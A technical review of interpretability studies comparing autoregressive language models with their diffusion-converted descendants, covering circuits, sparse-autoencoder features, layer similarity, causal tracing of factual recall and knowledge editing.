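A feature is a direction in the hidden state that stands for some property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a person. The further the hidden state extends in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the property. A neuron is a single coordinate of a vector and often responds to several unrelated properties. The role of a head or MLP is the job it does, such as copying names. The geometry of the hidden states is the lengths of whole vectors and the angles between them, regardless of what the vectors represent.

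Conversion could change the roles of individual components without changing the features in the hidden state. For example, if one head wrote the "Mary" signal into the residual stream before conversion and ten heads each write a tenth of it afterward, the resulting hidden state still contains the same feature.

### Component roles through the logit lens

Kong and colleagues argue that autoregressive models solve a task with a few specialised components, while converted models spread the work over many. Their main evidence comes from applying the logit lens to the 100 most important heads and MLPs in each circuit.

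For indirect object identification, they listed the ten highest-scoring tokens for each component and used a separate model to pick out the personal names. They then measured how strongly the component favours those names over the other tokens on its list:

$$\Delta\text{LME}=\log\frac{\text{mean of } e^{l_i}\text{ over the names}}{\text{mean of } e^{l_i}\text{ over the other tokens}}$$

Here $l_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Softmax probabilities are proportional to $e^{l_i}$, so a value of 0.90 means the average name gets about 2.5 times the probability of the average other token, while a value of 0.05 means it gets only 5% more. The table also gives the logit gap, which is the top token's logit minus the second's, and the entropy over the ten tokens, which is at most 2.30.

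| Model | Names in the top ten | Median name amplification | Median logit gap | Median entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 0.90 | 2.12 | 0.97 |
| Dream-7B | 13.2% | 0.31 | not reported | not reported |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.4% | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.81 |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | 8.6% | 0.05 | 0.49 | 2.01 |

In both pairs, names appear more often after conversion but stand out less when they do.

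The higher share of names in the converted models may be an artefact. Kong and colleagues read the original models across word positions, but read the converted models at fixed positions across denoising steps. A name mover head would not be expected to produce a name at "went" or "store", so including such positions would lower the share in the originals. This appears to have happened with Qwen2.5-7B, where a name is reported as the top candidate for 6% of the 100 components, but the lists of individual components include 14 heads with a name on top.

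Some of the drop in amplification, and so some of the apparent loss of specialisation, could be a change of scale. The lens multiplies a component's output by the output matrix, so halving the output halves every logit gap even if the output's direction stays the same. A working model rescales the final hidden state before applying the output matrix, so a component's influence depends on its size relative to the rest of the residual stream. Kong and colleagues' formula doesn't include this rescaling. On the greater-than task, the MLP in layer 26 has an average logit of 198 in Qwen2.5-7B and 7.6 in Dream-7B. Repeating the measurement with rescaled outputs would show how much of the drop is due to scale.

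On the greater-than and infilling tasks, the contrast is mostly between Qwen2.5-7B and the other three models. Its average logit gaps are 3.11 and 3.05, compared with 0.09 and 0.04 for Dream-7B. But LLaMA-2-7B, which is also autoregressive, has gaps of only 0.11 and 0.10, so by this measure it had little specialisation to lose when it was converted into DiffuLLaMA-7B (0.04 and 0.08).

Even Qwen2.5-7B's large averages probably come from a handful of components. If all 100 had a gap of 3.1, their entropy could not exceed about 1.2, but it averages about 2.2 on both tasks, close to the maximum, so most components must be nearly as diffuse as those of the other models. For Countdown, Kong and colleagues give examples instead of summary figures, and the examples for the LLaMA pair don't fit the claim very well. The strongest component listed for LLaMA-2-7B favours the word "pick", with an average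 logit of 6.2, while the strongest for DiffuLLaMA-7B favours digits, with 12.3.

### The same heads with the same names

The individual readings are better evidence of survival than the averages. In both LLaMA-2-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B, head 21 of layer 26 favours "Marian", and head 20 of layer 23 favours "Sarah" followed by "Vir". Since head numbers are arbitrary, this match is strong evidence that both heads survived the conversion. The layer 23 head's probability for "Sarah" falls from 0.004 to 0.0004, which could mean that the head plays a weaker role or only that its output is smaller.

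A useless quirk also survived. The layer 1 MLP's top candidate is "sierp", a piece of a Polish word, with probability 0.87 before conversion and 0.55 after. Nothing about English sentences with two names would lead a model to develop this quirk, so convergence is a poor explanation for its presence in both models.

Dream-7B has no comparable matches among the published examples. Its most strongly aligned components for indirect object identification are MLPs that favour words such as "Browser" and "Kremlin". Kong and colleagues therefore describe DiffuLLaMA-7B as largely keeping its parent's name heads and Dream-7B as departing from them. Yet median amplification is higher for Dream-7B (0.31) than for DiffuLLaMA-7B (0.05). The median describes a typical component among the 100, so it can fall to almost zero even if a few important heads keep their original function.

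### Neurons in the early layers

The circuits for Countdown and infilling move towards the early layers after conversion, so Kong and colleagues also examined individual neurons in layers 0 to 4. They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the residual stream. For each neuron, they collected the inputs that activated it most and automatically generated a label.

Kong and colleagues publish category counts only for LLaMA-2-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B. On indirect object identification, LLaMA-2-7B had 2,821 neurons labelled as responding to descriptive adjectives, and the next category had 104. On Countdown, it had 1,012 for numerical values and 226 in the next category. DiffuLLaMA-7B's largest category had only 193 neurons on indirect object identification and 207 on Countdown. They conclude that conversion replaced a sharp, task-dependent specialisation with a flatter one that varies little between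 tasks.

The labels are too unreliable to support much. On Countdown, DiffuLLaMA-7B's largest category is "synonyms for happiness or joy", although the prompts contain little more than a target and a few numbers. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy and that a single coordinate may not mean anything, so they interpret only the totals. But using totals doesn't fix the problem if the labelling fails more often for one model than for the other.

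The summary statistics are also hard to reconcile with the counts. The reported standard deviation across categories is 370 for autoregressive models and 203 for converted ones. Counts between 0 and 207 cannot have a standard deviation much above 104, so the 203 must include other data, perhaps from Dream-7B.

A simpler comparison, without labels, would be to run LLaMA-2-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B on the same text and correlate each coordinate's activations across the two models. The coordinates can be matched because DiffuLLaMA-7B started from LLaMA-2-7B's weights, so coordinate 500 of layer 3, for example, was initially the same coordinate in both.

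### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for features without assuming that each coordinate has a meaning. It is a small network that approximates a hidden state $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h=\text{ReLU}(W_E x+b_E),\qquad \hat{x}=W_D h+b_D$$

Each entry of $h$ gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_D$ gives its direction. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $h$ at zero.

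In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same six layers and text corpus for both models. They did the same for LLaDA-8B and LLaMA-3-8B. For the diffusion models, they trained one set of autoencoders on masked positions and another on visible ones.

Many of the resulting features make sense to a human reader. The researchers had a language model describe what activates a feature, then tested whether the description could predict which new passages would activate it. The descriptions scored 100% for a feature for the letters "ht" and 93% for one for the Internet of Things, but only 29% for a supposed feature for the letter "e".

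This shows that a diffusion model can have readable features, but not that Dream-7B inherited them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compare how well the Dream and Qwen autoencoders reconstruct hidden states and how well their features steer the output, but they don't match one model's features with the other's. Separately trained autoencoders order their features arbitrarily, so features would have to be matched by similar directions or by activity in the same passages.

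Replacing a hidden state with its reconstruction loses information, so it normally increases a model's prediction error. In Dream-7B's early layers, however, reconstructions built from few features reduced the error. The effect also appeared in LLaDA-8B but was absent or much weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, so it probably comes from diffusion training. The reconstruction may filter out noise from the random masking.

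The steering results are harder to attribute to the features themselves. To steer a model, the researchers add a feature's direction to the hidden state, then score how far the text moves towards the feature's concept, adjusting for changes in fluency. In layer 27, the last layer, Qwen2.5-7B scored −0.02 and Dream-7B scored between 0.29 and 0.38. In layer 14, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher, at 0.14 compared with 0.01 to 0.11 for Dream-7B. But the researchers steered Dream-7B at every position on each of 30 denoising steps, while Qwen2.5-7B wrote its text in a single left-to-right pass. The repeated steering could explain Dream-7B's higher score in the last layer.

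Another experiment in the same study is a good template for testing conversion. Wang, Jiang and colleagues took autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream-7B and inserted them into the instruction-tuned version. They worked almost as well as autoencoders trained on the tuned model itself at five of the six layers, but did noticeably worse at layer 27.

Instruction tuning is a milder change than conversion because it doesn't alter the attention mask or introduce a diffusion objective. Inserting Qwen2.5-7B's autoencoders into Dream-7B would extend the test to conversion. If the reconstructions were good, Dream-7B's hidden states would still be combinations of Qwen2.5-7B's feature directions. Researchers would then need to check whether each direction still responds to the same kind of text.

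Such a test would have to specify a denoising step, because the diffusion model has no single set of features at "Mary" to compare with the parent's. Wang, Jiang and colleagues followed Dream-7B's strongest features through 800 GSM8K problems and found that those in deep layers kept changing after the sampler had chosen a word. These features changed more when the sampler started with the blanks it could predict most confidently (56% to 59% accuracy) than when it filled them in random order (8%).

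### Layer-to-layer similarity

Evidence about geometry points towards inheritance. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, measured how much each layer changes the direction of the hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They used the cosine similarity between consecutive layers:

$$\text{sim}_\ell=\frac{h_\ell\cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+1}\rVert}$$

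A value of 1 means the layer left the direction unchanged. In LLaDA-8B, the similarity stays above 0.95 for about the first 13 of 32 layers, then falls. Dream-7B has no such plateau. Its curve closely follows Qwen2.5-7B's, with lower values from about layer 2 onwards.

The researchers found the same grouping when they compared neighbouring tokens within a layer. Neighbours' hidden states are very similar in LLaDA-8B's early layers but differ considerably at every depth in Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Goel and colleagues call these large differences a recency bias, but the measurement doesn't establish one, because two neighbours can have different hidden states without either depending mainly on recent words.

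This is fairly good evidence of inheritance, because Dream-7B still resembles Qwen2.5-7B more than it resembles a native diffusion model. However, its attention sinks are closer to a native diffusion model's than to Qwen2.5-7B's, so a model can keep its parent's pattern in one respect and lose it in another.

LLaDA-8B is only a rough control, however, so its plateau may not come from diffusion training. Adding LLaMA-3-8B, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues use as LLaDA-8B's autoregressive counterpart, would help test this. If LLaMA-3-8B had the plateau too, diffusion training would no longer be the obvious explanation.

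### Why matching profiles don't mean matching vectors

Goel and colleagues compare each layer of a model with the next layer of the same model. They never compare Dream-7B's vectors with Qwen2.5-7B's. Two models can have identical similarity profiles from this layer-to-layer comparison even if their hidden states are entirely different.

A two-dimensional example makes this clear. Suppose that a layer in the original model changes the hidden state from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine of 0.8. In the converted model, the same layer changes it from (0, 1) to (−0.6, 0.8), and the cosine is again 0.8. Yet at both layers, the cosine between the original's vector and the converted model's vector is 0. In general, if $Q$ is any rotation, then

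$$(Qh_\ell)\cdot(Qh_{\ell+1})=h_\ell\cdot h_{\ell+1}$$

so rotating every hidden state leaves the profile exactly as it was.

A complete rotation is unlikely because Dream-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B's weights and nothing required everything to rotate at once. Smaller changes could still add up without affecting the profile much. One could test this directly by running both models on the same visible text and calculating the cosine between their hidden states at each layer and position. Running Dream-7B once with full attention and once with a causal mask would separate the effect of attending to later words from the effect of the changed weights.

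### Skipping layers

Goel and colleagues also tested whether a model can do without layers that barely change the hidden state. They removed the layers with the highest similarity, never two in a row, and passed the hidden state straight to the next layer. The table shows the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged here over two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH500) and two coding tests (HumanEval and MBPP).

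| Model | 2 layers skipped | 4 layers skipped | 6 layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 102% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85% | 43% | 5% |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 85% | 29% | 4% |
| Dream-7B (base) | 78% | 65% | 17% |

LLaDA-8B is far more robust than the others, keeping 74% of its performance with eight of its 32 layers skipped. The difference in depth doesn't explain the gap, because the others have 28 layers, so each skipped layer is only a slightly larger part of their networks. The ability to revise text over many steps alone doesn't explain it either, since Dream-7B also generates text that way.

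Layers that are dispensable individually can still matter together. LLaDA-8B kept only 40% of its GSM8K score when it skipped eight layers and could skip adjacent ones, compared with 94% when it could not skip adjacent layers.

Dream-7B seems to depend on its depth about as much as its parent, Qwen2.5-7B, which agrees with the similarity profiles. Goel and colleagues conclude that diffusion training made Dream-7B somewhat more tolerant of skipped layers, but they compare its base version with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. When both models are instruction-tuned, Dream-7B does worse with four layers skipped and about the same with two or six. The results for base Dream-7B are also erratic. On MBPP, it kept 48% of its score with two layers skipped and 91% with three.

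### Holding the hidden states in place

A more active approach is to pull the hidden states towards the parent's during conversion and see whether the result improves. In *Don't Retrain, Align*, Peng, Fox and colleagues did this with small Qwen3 models. They keep a frozen copy of the original, which reads the intact text under a causal mask. The model under conversion reads the masked text with full attention, and its training loss has an added term:

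$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\left(1-\cos\left(h^{\text{conv}}_{\ell,i},\,h^{\text{orig}}_{\ell,i}\right)\right)$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $I$ is the set of positions compared, and $\lambda$ is 10 by default. Unlike the similarity profiles, this loss compares the two models' vectors directly. All runs, with and without alignment, include another auxiliary loss that gives more weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently.

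The researchers trained the models on code and tested them on HumanEval, counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts passed (pass@10). After 200,000 steps, alignment had raised the score from 24.9% to 31.0% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 31.1% to 40.5% for the one with 1.7 billion. That is about 10 and 15 more of the benchmark's 164 problems solved. The researchers report no error bars, and two sizes are too few to establish their claim that larger models benefit more.

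The gain depends on which layers are aligned and how. For the smaller model, aligning only the lowest third of the layers gave 25.0%, no better than ordinary conversion. Aligning only the middle third gave 31.1% and only the top third 31.7%, as good as aligning every layer. The lower layers might stay close to the parent's without alignment, or their closeness might not matter for writing code. Matching the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions also gave 25.0%. Weak alignment, with $\lambda$ set to 1, gave 22.6%, slightly worse than no alignment.

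Apart from any preservation, alignment may also help by giving the converted model a second, richer target to predict. At a masked position, the frozen original receives the word that the converted model has to predict, so the original's hidden state there contains information about that word. How much this matters depends on which positions the loss covers. Peng and colleagues include every position in their main text but only masked positions in their appendix. The masked-only version doesn't directly require the model to keep its old representations of visible words. Training a control on the original's output probabilities instead of its hidden states would help separate the effect of preservation from that of the additional training signal.

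### Freezing parts and keeping weights close

Peng and colleagues also froze the token embeddings, the output matrix and all the MLPs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so only the attention and normalisation layers could change. Training ran up to twice as fast, and the pass@10 score rose slightly. Conversion therefore doesn't require new MLP weights, at least for code. The result is also relevant to factual knowledge, because researchers often locate recalled facts in MLPs.

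Every run in the freezing experiment used alignment, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary conversion would do as well with frozen MLPs. Kuiper and Bagheri froze far more without alignment and got working models, though performance dropped considerably in some cases. A frozen MLP's role may also change, because it still turns a given input into the same output, but the attention heads below it may now send it different inputs.

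*Efficient-DLM* tries to preserve the original model by using a block-wise attention pattern that keeps the weights closer to their original values. According to Peng and colleagues, that work treats preserving the original model's useful properties as important for both quality and speed. But distance between weights is only a rough guide to what survives, because a small change to one head's queries can completely redirect its attention, while a larger change elsewhere may have no visible effect.

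These results don't show that ordinary conversion preserves hidden states, and the gain from alignment suggests, if anything, that it doesn't. If the middle and upper layers had stayed close to the parent's without the alignment loss, that loss would have had little to correct. The crucial measurement is the cosine similarity between the original model's hidden states and those of the model converted without alignment. Peng and colleagues had both models and the code to calculate it, but they don't appear to report it.

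### Changed circuits and familiar geometry in Dream-7B

Dream-7B shares only a minority of circuit edges with Qwen2.5-7B, and its Countdown circuit is centred on much earlier layers, which suggests that its internals were reorganised. However, its hidden states change from layer to layer much as Qwen2.5-7B's do, so by that measure its internals seem inherited.

Both findings can be true because circuit tracing scores the individual contributions to a hidden state, while layer similarity depends on their total. If ten heads take over one head's function, the circuit changes a lot, but the total may stay the same.

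Task information can also be too small a part of the hidden state to change its overall direction much. If the signal separating "Mary" from "John" accounts for 1% of a hidden state's squared length, reversing only that signal still gives a cosine of 0.98 between the old state and the new one. The two states are nearly identical by this measure, even though they make different answers more likely.

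The two sets of findings conflict over how diffusion training generally affects early layers. Kong and colleagues interpret the early-layer shift on Countdown as a response to tasks that require planning across a whole sequence. If diffusion training usually moved this planning to the early layers, those layers should be especially important in a native diffusion model, but in LLaDA-8B they are the easiest to skip. With six layers skipped, most of them in the first 60% of the network, LLaDA-8B keeps 94% of its score on GSM8K, which also requires multi-step arithmetic. The early-layer shift may therefore be specific to converted models or to Countdown. Tracing a Countdown circuit in LLaDA-8B would help decide between these explanations.

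A sharper comparison of Dream-7B with its parent would isolate the task information. Researchers could run each model on an original prompt and a corrupted one, and subtract the hidden states:

$$d_\ell=h_\ell(\text{original prompt})-h_\ell(\text{corrupted prompt})$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share, including most of the general geometry. The cosine between Qwen2.5-7B's $d_\ell$ and Dream-7B's would then show whether the models represent the difference between "Mary" and "John" in the same direction. A high cosine alongside low edge overlap would mean that new components write the old information, while a low cosine would mean that the information has a new form despite the matching profiles. In the LLaMA pair, a high cosine is likely in the later layers because of the heads that still favour "Marian" and "Sarah". For Dream-7B, the published evidence doesn't support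 one outcome over the other.

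## How facts are recalled before and after conversion

Comparing hidden states has not settled how much Dream-7B still uses Qwen2.5-7B's internal representations. Factual recall allows a more direct test, because researchers can find where a model retrieves a fact, change the fact there, and check whether the answer changes.

A model can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" only by using information stored in its weights. This fact has a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (is in) and an object (Paris).

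### The account for autoregressive models

In an autoregressive model, recall starts at the last token of the subject, here "Tower". This is the first position that can attend to the whole name, and attention in the early layers can combine the name's tokens there. MLPs in the early to middle layers then add associated information to the hidden state, such as the tower's city and its designer. The causal mask prevents "Tower" from attending to "is in", so the MLPs add these attributes regardless of how the prompt continues. In later layers, attention at the last word, "in", extracts the city from the hidden state at "Tower".

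Meng and colleagues located the MLP stage in GPT models in 2022, and Geva and colleagues described the later extraction in 2023. Meng and colleagues treat the MLP as a kind of lookup table. Its last step multiplies a vector $k$, the key, by a matrix $W$ to produce a vector $v$, the value:

$$Wk=v$$

At "Tower", the key identifies the subject, and the value holds what the model associates with it.

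Under a causal mask, the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" produce the same key at "Tower". After conversion the keys can differ, because "Tower" can attend to the words after it. A converted model might therefore look up facts in the same MLPs as its parent but with a different key. The MLP weights may hardly need to change, since conversion can work with every MLP frozen.

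### Causal tracing

The evidence for the MLP stage comes from causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and predicts "Paris". In the corrupted run, researchers add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about. They then repeat the corrupted run but restore one internal state to its clean value. The normalised indirect effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

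$$100\times\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run, and 0.40 after researchers restore the MLP output at "Tower". Restoring the output recovers 0.30 of the 0.50 drop, so the effect is 60%.

Restoring a single MLP usually changes little, so researchers restore about ten neighbouring layers at once. A peak at layer 6 therefore means the layers around it matter together, but doesn't isolate the effect of layer 6 itself.

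### The same site, with weaker peaks

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two pairs of instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B, and LLaMA-3-8B and LLaDA-8B. For each model, they kept only facts that it already answered correctly with a single token. For the diffusion models, they added eight masks to the end of the prompt and measured the answer's probability at the first mask in one pass.

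In all four models, the early effect is centred on the last subject token in the early to middle layers and comes mainly from the MLPs. All four also have a later effect near the answer, which comes mainly from attention in the upper layers. Two other methods, a gradient estimate and switching off groups of MLPs, ranked the layers of Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B in nearly the same order as causal tracing, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98.

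The early peaks are lower in the diffusion models. Part of the gap could come from differences in confidence, because tracing gives sharper results when a model assigns a high probability to the correct answer. Park and Jo therefore grouped the facts by this probability for each model. The table gives the peak effect, in per cent, for three of their nine groups.

| Probability of the correct answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B |
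|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 84 | 34 | 71 | 21 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 66 | 41 | 76 | 19 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 93 | 67 | 86 | 49 |

The diffusion model has the lower peak in every group, so confidence doesn't explain the gap. Park and Jo conclude that recall is more spread out across layers and positions in diffusion models.

Bidirectional attention could also lower the tracing peaks without any change in how the model recalls facts. In Dream-7B, noise in the subject reaches every position, including the words before the subject, which the causal mask keeps it from reaching in Qwen2.5-7B. The other subject tokens in Dream-7B can also each hold information about the full name. Restoring only the last subject token leaves all of these other positions corrupted. Tracing Qwen2.5-7B with its causal mask removed and no further training would show how much of the drop comes from the mask alone.

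Dream-7B's peak lies between those of Qwen2.5-7B and LLaDA-8B in all nine groups. This order is consistent with Dream-7B having kept part of a more concentrated recall process, but differences in data and training could also produce it.

In an appendix, Park and Jo report results for LLaMA-2-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B, and for GPT-2 medium and its DiffuGPT counterpart. In all four models, the MLP effect stays within the subject and in the early layers. It is strongest at the last subject token in every model except DiffuGPT, where it is strongest at the first, so conversion seems to have moved the site slightly in the GPT-2 pair. Such a move is possible because earlier subject tokens can attend to the rest of the name once the causal mask is gone, but it didn't happen in DiffuLLaMA-7B.

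LLaDA-8B, a native diffusion model, also has the site, so finding it in Dream-7B doesn't by itself show that Dream-7B inherited it. Evidence of inheritance would have to come from a feature that Dream-7B shares with its parent but LLaDA-8B lacks.

### Early attention in the Qwen family

Park and Jo found one mechanism that may have survived conversion. In Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B, but not in the other pair, attention in the early layers also contributes to factual recall at the last subject token. They regard this as consistent with Dream-7B having been initialized from Qwen2.5-7B.

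The same peculiarity appears in other Qwen models. Choe, Cho and colleagues ran causal tracing on 17 autoregressive models, with 100 facts each, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). In most GPT and LLaMA models, the early effect at the last subject token came from MLPs. In the Qwen2.5 models, including the 7B version, early attention had a large effect too.

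The early attention effect also seems to survive further training. Choe and colleagues tested models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and LLaMA models on the output of its reasoning model R1. The Qwen-based models had the effect, and the LLaMA-based ones showed no clear sign of it. This training was a milder change than conversion because it kept the causal mask and the next-word objective, but the result makes it more plausible that Dream-7B inherited the effect.

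The role of this attention is less clear. In one test, Choe and colleagues restored the hidden state but left the output of selected attention layers corrupted. This reduced the recovered probability by only 8% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while doing the same to MLPs reduced it by 84%. The reductions in LLaMA-3.2-1B were 11% and 89%, so by this test Qwen's attention is not unusual. In another test, they set the output of five consecutive attention layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 candidate words were plausibly related to the subject. Zeroing early attention layers greatly reduced this count in most Qwen models.

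Choe and colleagues put more trust in the result from zeroing, because information can bypass a single corrupted attention layer. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention. A more modest interpretation is that early attention assembles the subject's name and the MLPs then look it up. In that case, blocking attention would damage recall even if attention stored no facts.

### Relation words at the subject

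*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) argues that diffusion models use early attention to mix the relation into the subject before they look up the fact. In "The Eiffel Tower is in \_\_\_", attention would copy information about "is in" to the position of "Tower", and the MLPs would then look up the tower's location instead of everything associated with the tower.

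Most of their evidence comes from LLaDA-8B. They corrupted the prompt by replacing the subject with mask symbols, which are a normal input for a diffusion model, rather than by adding noise. The clean prompt masked only the object. They measured recovery with the same ratio as in ordinary causal tracing, where 1 means full recovery.

When they restored one layer at a time at the subject, only the attention in layer 0 had a sizeable effect, about 0.23. No single MLP exceeded about 0.03. Restoring groups of components gave much larger effects:

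| Restored at the subject in LLaDA-8B | Effect |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

The separate effects of the attention and the MLPs add up to 1.02, so the joint figure of 0.943 is about what one would expect if each contributed independently. Guo and colleagues take the joint figure as a sign that the MLPs work on what layer-0 attention has written, but this experiment can't show what an MLP reads, because restoring its output bypasses its input.

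A more specific experiment limited what the subject tokens could attend to in layer 0. The attention kept 84% of its effect when they could attend only to the relation words, 21% when they could attend only to one another, 3% when each could attend only to itself, and none when they could attend only to the masks. The 84% is a share of layer 0's effect of 0.238, not of the whole recovery, and it is imprecise because the underlying estimate is 0.199 with a standard error of 0.044.

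This result is puzzling because the relation words are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, and layer 0 heads compute their values directly from the input tokens. The values copied from "is in" therefore can't contain information about which landmark is the subject. Only the attention weights, which depend on the query at the subject, can carry that information. They may carry enough to explain the effect, or part of the effect may come from making cities in general more likely. Measuring the probability of "Paris" relative to "Rome", and not just that of "Paris", would distinguish these explanations.

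After the early layers, the recovered information stays at the subject until around layers 25 to 28 of 32, when it moves to the blank. LLaDA-8B therefore transfers information from subject to answer late, as autoregressive models do. If Guo and colleagues are right, however, the relation has already influenced the lookup by then.

### What the Dream-7B replication establishes

Guo and colleagues say that the mechanism replicates in Dream-7B. They traced 432 facts through the network but did not repeat the experiment that limited attention to particular words. Their results can therefore show where attention matters for recall in Dream-7B, but not that the attention carries the relation. They did not trace Qwen2.5-7B.

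In Dream-7B, attention at the subject has an effect of about 0.25 in layers 0 to 5 and almost none from layer 6. Guo and colleagues describe the trace as covering each layer separately, but a single effect in layer 0 would produce a plateau of the same shape if measured with ten-layer windows, because windows centred in the usual way include layer 0 only up to a centre of layer 5. If they did use windows, Dream-7B resembles LLaDA-8B in having one important attention layer. If they did not, six layers contribute in Dream-7B, and the resemblance is much looser.

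Dream-7B also has a late attention peak of about 0.20 at the relation words, in layers 18 to 23, while LLaDA-8B has no such peak. Guo and colleagues treat it as Dream-7B's version of the transfer from subject to blank. However, because of the output shift, Dream-7B's answer comes from the hidden state at "in", which is itself a relation word. In the autoregressive account, attention in the later layers extracts the city at that same position, so the peak may more specifically be the parent model's extraction step, still at its old position.

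Guo and colleagues also report a growing effect at the mask in the last few layers, which fits this explanation badly because a model with the output shift should be computing the word after the blank at that point. The effect could arise because some answers have more than one token, or because Guo and colleagues relabelled positions to allow for the shift. Tracing Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B on the same single-token facts, with "in" plotted separately from the other relation words, would resolve this.

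A separate experiment does show relation information at the subject in Dream-7B, though it tested document search rather than recall. Guo and colleagues took the hidden state at an entity's name, such as a film title, from a query that asked for one of four relations, such as its director. They compared this state with the states at the same name in four short statements, one per relation. After the first layer, the query's state was closest to the one from the statement with the correct relation 54% of the time. When they removed what layer-0 attention had copied from the relation words, the figure fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Removing comparable amounts of attention from other words did not cause a similar drop.

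The fall to chance was almost inevitable, because relation words can influence the subject's state within the first layer only through layer-0 attention. The 54% accuracy before removal is more informative, as is the result at the key of the layer 1 MLP. Accuracy there fell from 42% to 30%, so the relation reaches the kind of vector that an MLP uses for lookup.

Qwen2.5-7B can't do this when the relation follows the subject, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in". The routing in Dream-7B must therefore have come from the conversion, though opening the mask may have produced some of it without any training. Repeating the search experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with its mask open and its weights unchanged would show how much.

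### Same place, perhaps a different key

Both studies trace fact recall in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B to the early-layer MLPs at the subject. They appear to disagree about early attention in LLaDA-8B, which matters in Guo and colleagues' trace but does not stand out in Park and Jo's. If early attention does matter in LLaDA-8B, a native diffusion model, then finding that it matters in Dream-7B is weaker evidence that Dream-7B inherited this from Qwen2.5-7B.

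The type of corruption most likely explains the disagreement. Noise added to the subject's input stays in the residual stream and could obscure a small contribution from attention. A mask symbol is a familiar input that carries no information about the subject, so the same contribution would be easier to detect.

The studies also restored different positions. Park and Jo restored one token at a time, while Guo and colleagues restored the whole subject. This probably helps explain why the early peak in LLaDA-8B is below 50% in Park and Jo's study, while the early block recovers 94% in Guo and colleagues' study. In a model with open attention, each subject token could take part in the lookup.

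Guo and colleagues found a second MLP peak in layers 18 to 25 of LLaDA-8B when they restored layers in windows of ten. When they restored one layer at a time, they found many small effects instead, so the windows explain the peak. Windows can't explain the missing attention effect, because Park and Jo's windows around the first layers also included layer 0.

Instruction tuning doesn't seem to be the explanation either. Park and Jo mainly studied instruction-tuned models, but they also found the same MLP site in DiffuLLaMA-7B, which isn't instruction-tuned. In the search experiment, relation information appeared at the subject in Dream-7B, which is instruction-tuned. Still, nobody has traced the base and tuned versions of one model with the same method.

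A fairer comparison would replace the subject with another real one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Brandenburg Gate is in". This substitution works for both autoregressive and diffusion models and needs neither noise nor a mask in the subject. Until someone runs this comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, the early attention in Dream-7B suggests inheritance but doesn't establish it.

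### Rewriting a fact at the shared site

Editing tests whether a site controls the answer. Suppose that a researcher wants the model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The usual method first searches for a new value $v^*$ that makes the model predict "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output at "Tower". It then changes the weights so that the old key produces the new value. For a single fact and a single layer, the change is

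$$\Delta=(v^*-Wk)\,k^\top\left(C+kk^\top\right)^{-1}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that the layer receives from ordinary text, and its scale sets how strongly the edit protects existing associations. $C$ limits the change along directions that many other inputs use. MEMIT, the method that Park and Jo adapted, spreads the change over several neighbouring layers.

After 500 facts were edited at once in each model, nearly all with single-token answers, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer for all 500 and Dream-7B for 97%. LLaMA-3-8B did so for 99% and LLaDA-8B for 91%. In both diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, editing worked best at the last subject token and much less well at tokens after the subject.

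In DiffuLLaMA-7B, edits also worked best at the last subject token, where 96% succeeded. Edits at the mask never worked in this model, but 52% of them worked in LLaDA-1.5, a further-trained version of LLaDA-8B. DiffuLLaMA-7B's output shift could explain the difference, because it means a change at the mask can influence the answer only indirectly. However, 25% of edits at the mask worked in DiffuGPT, which has the same shift.

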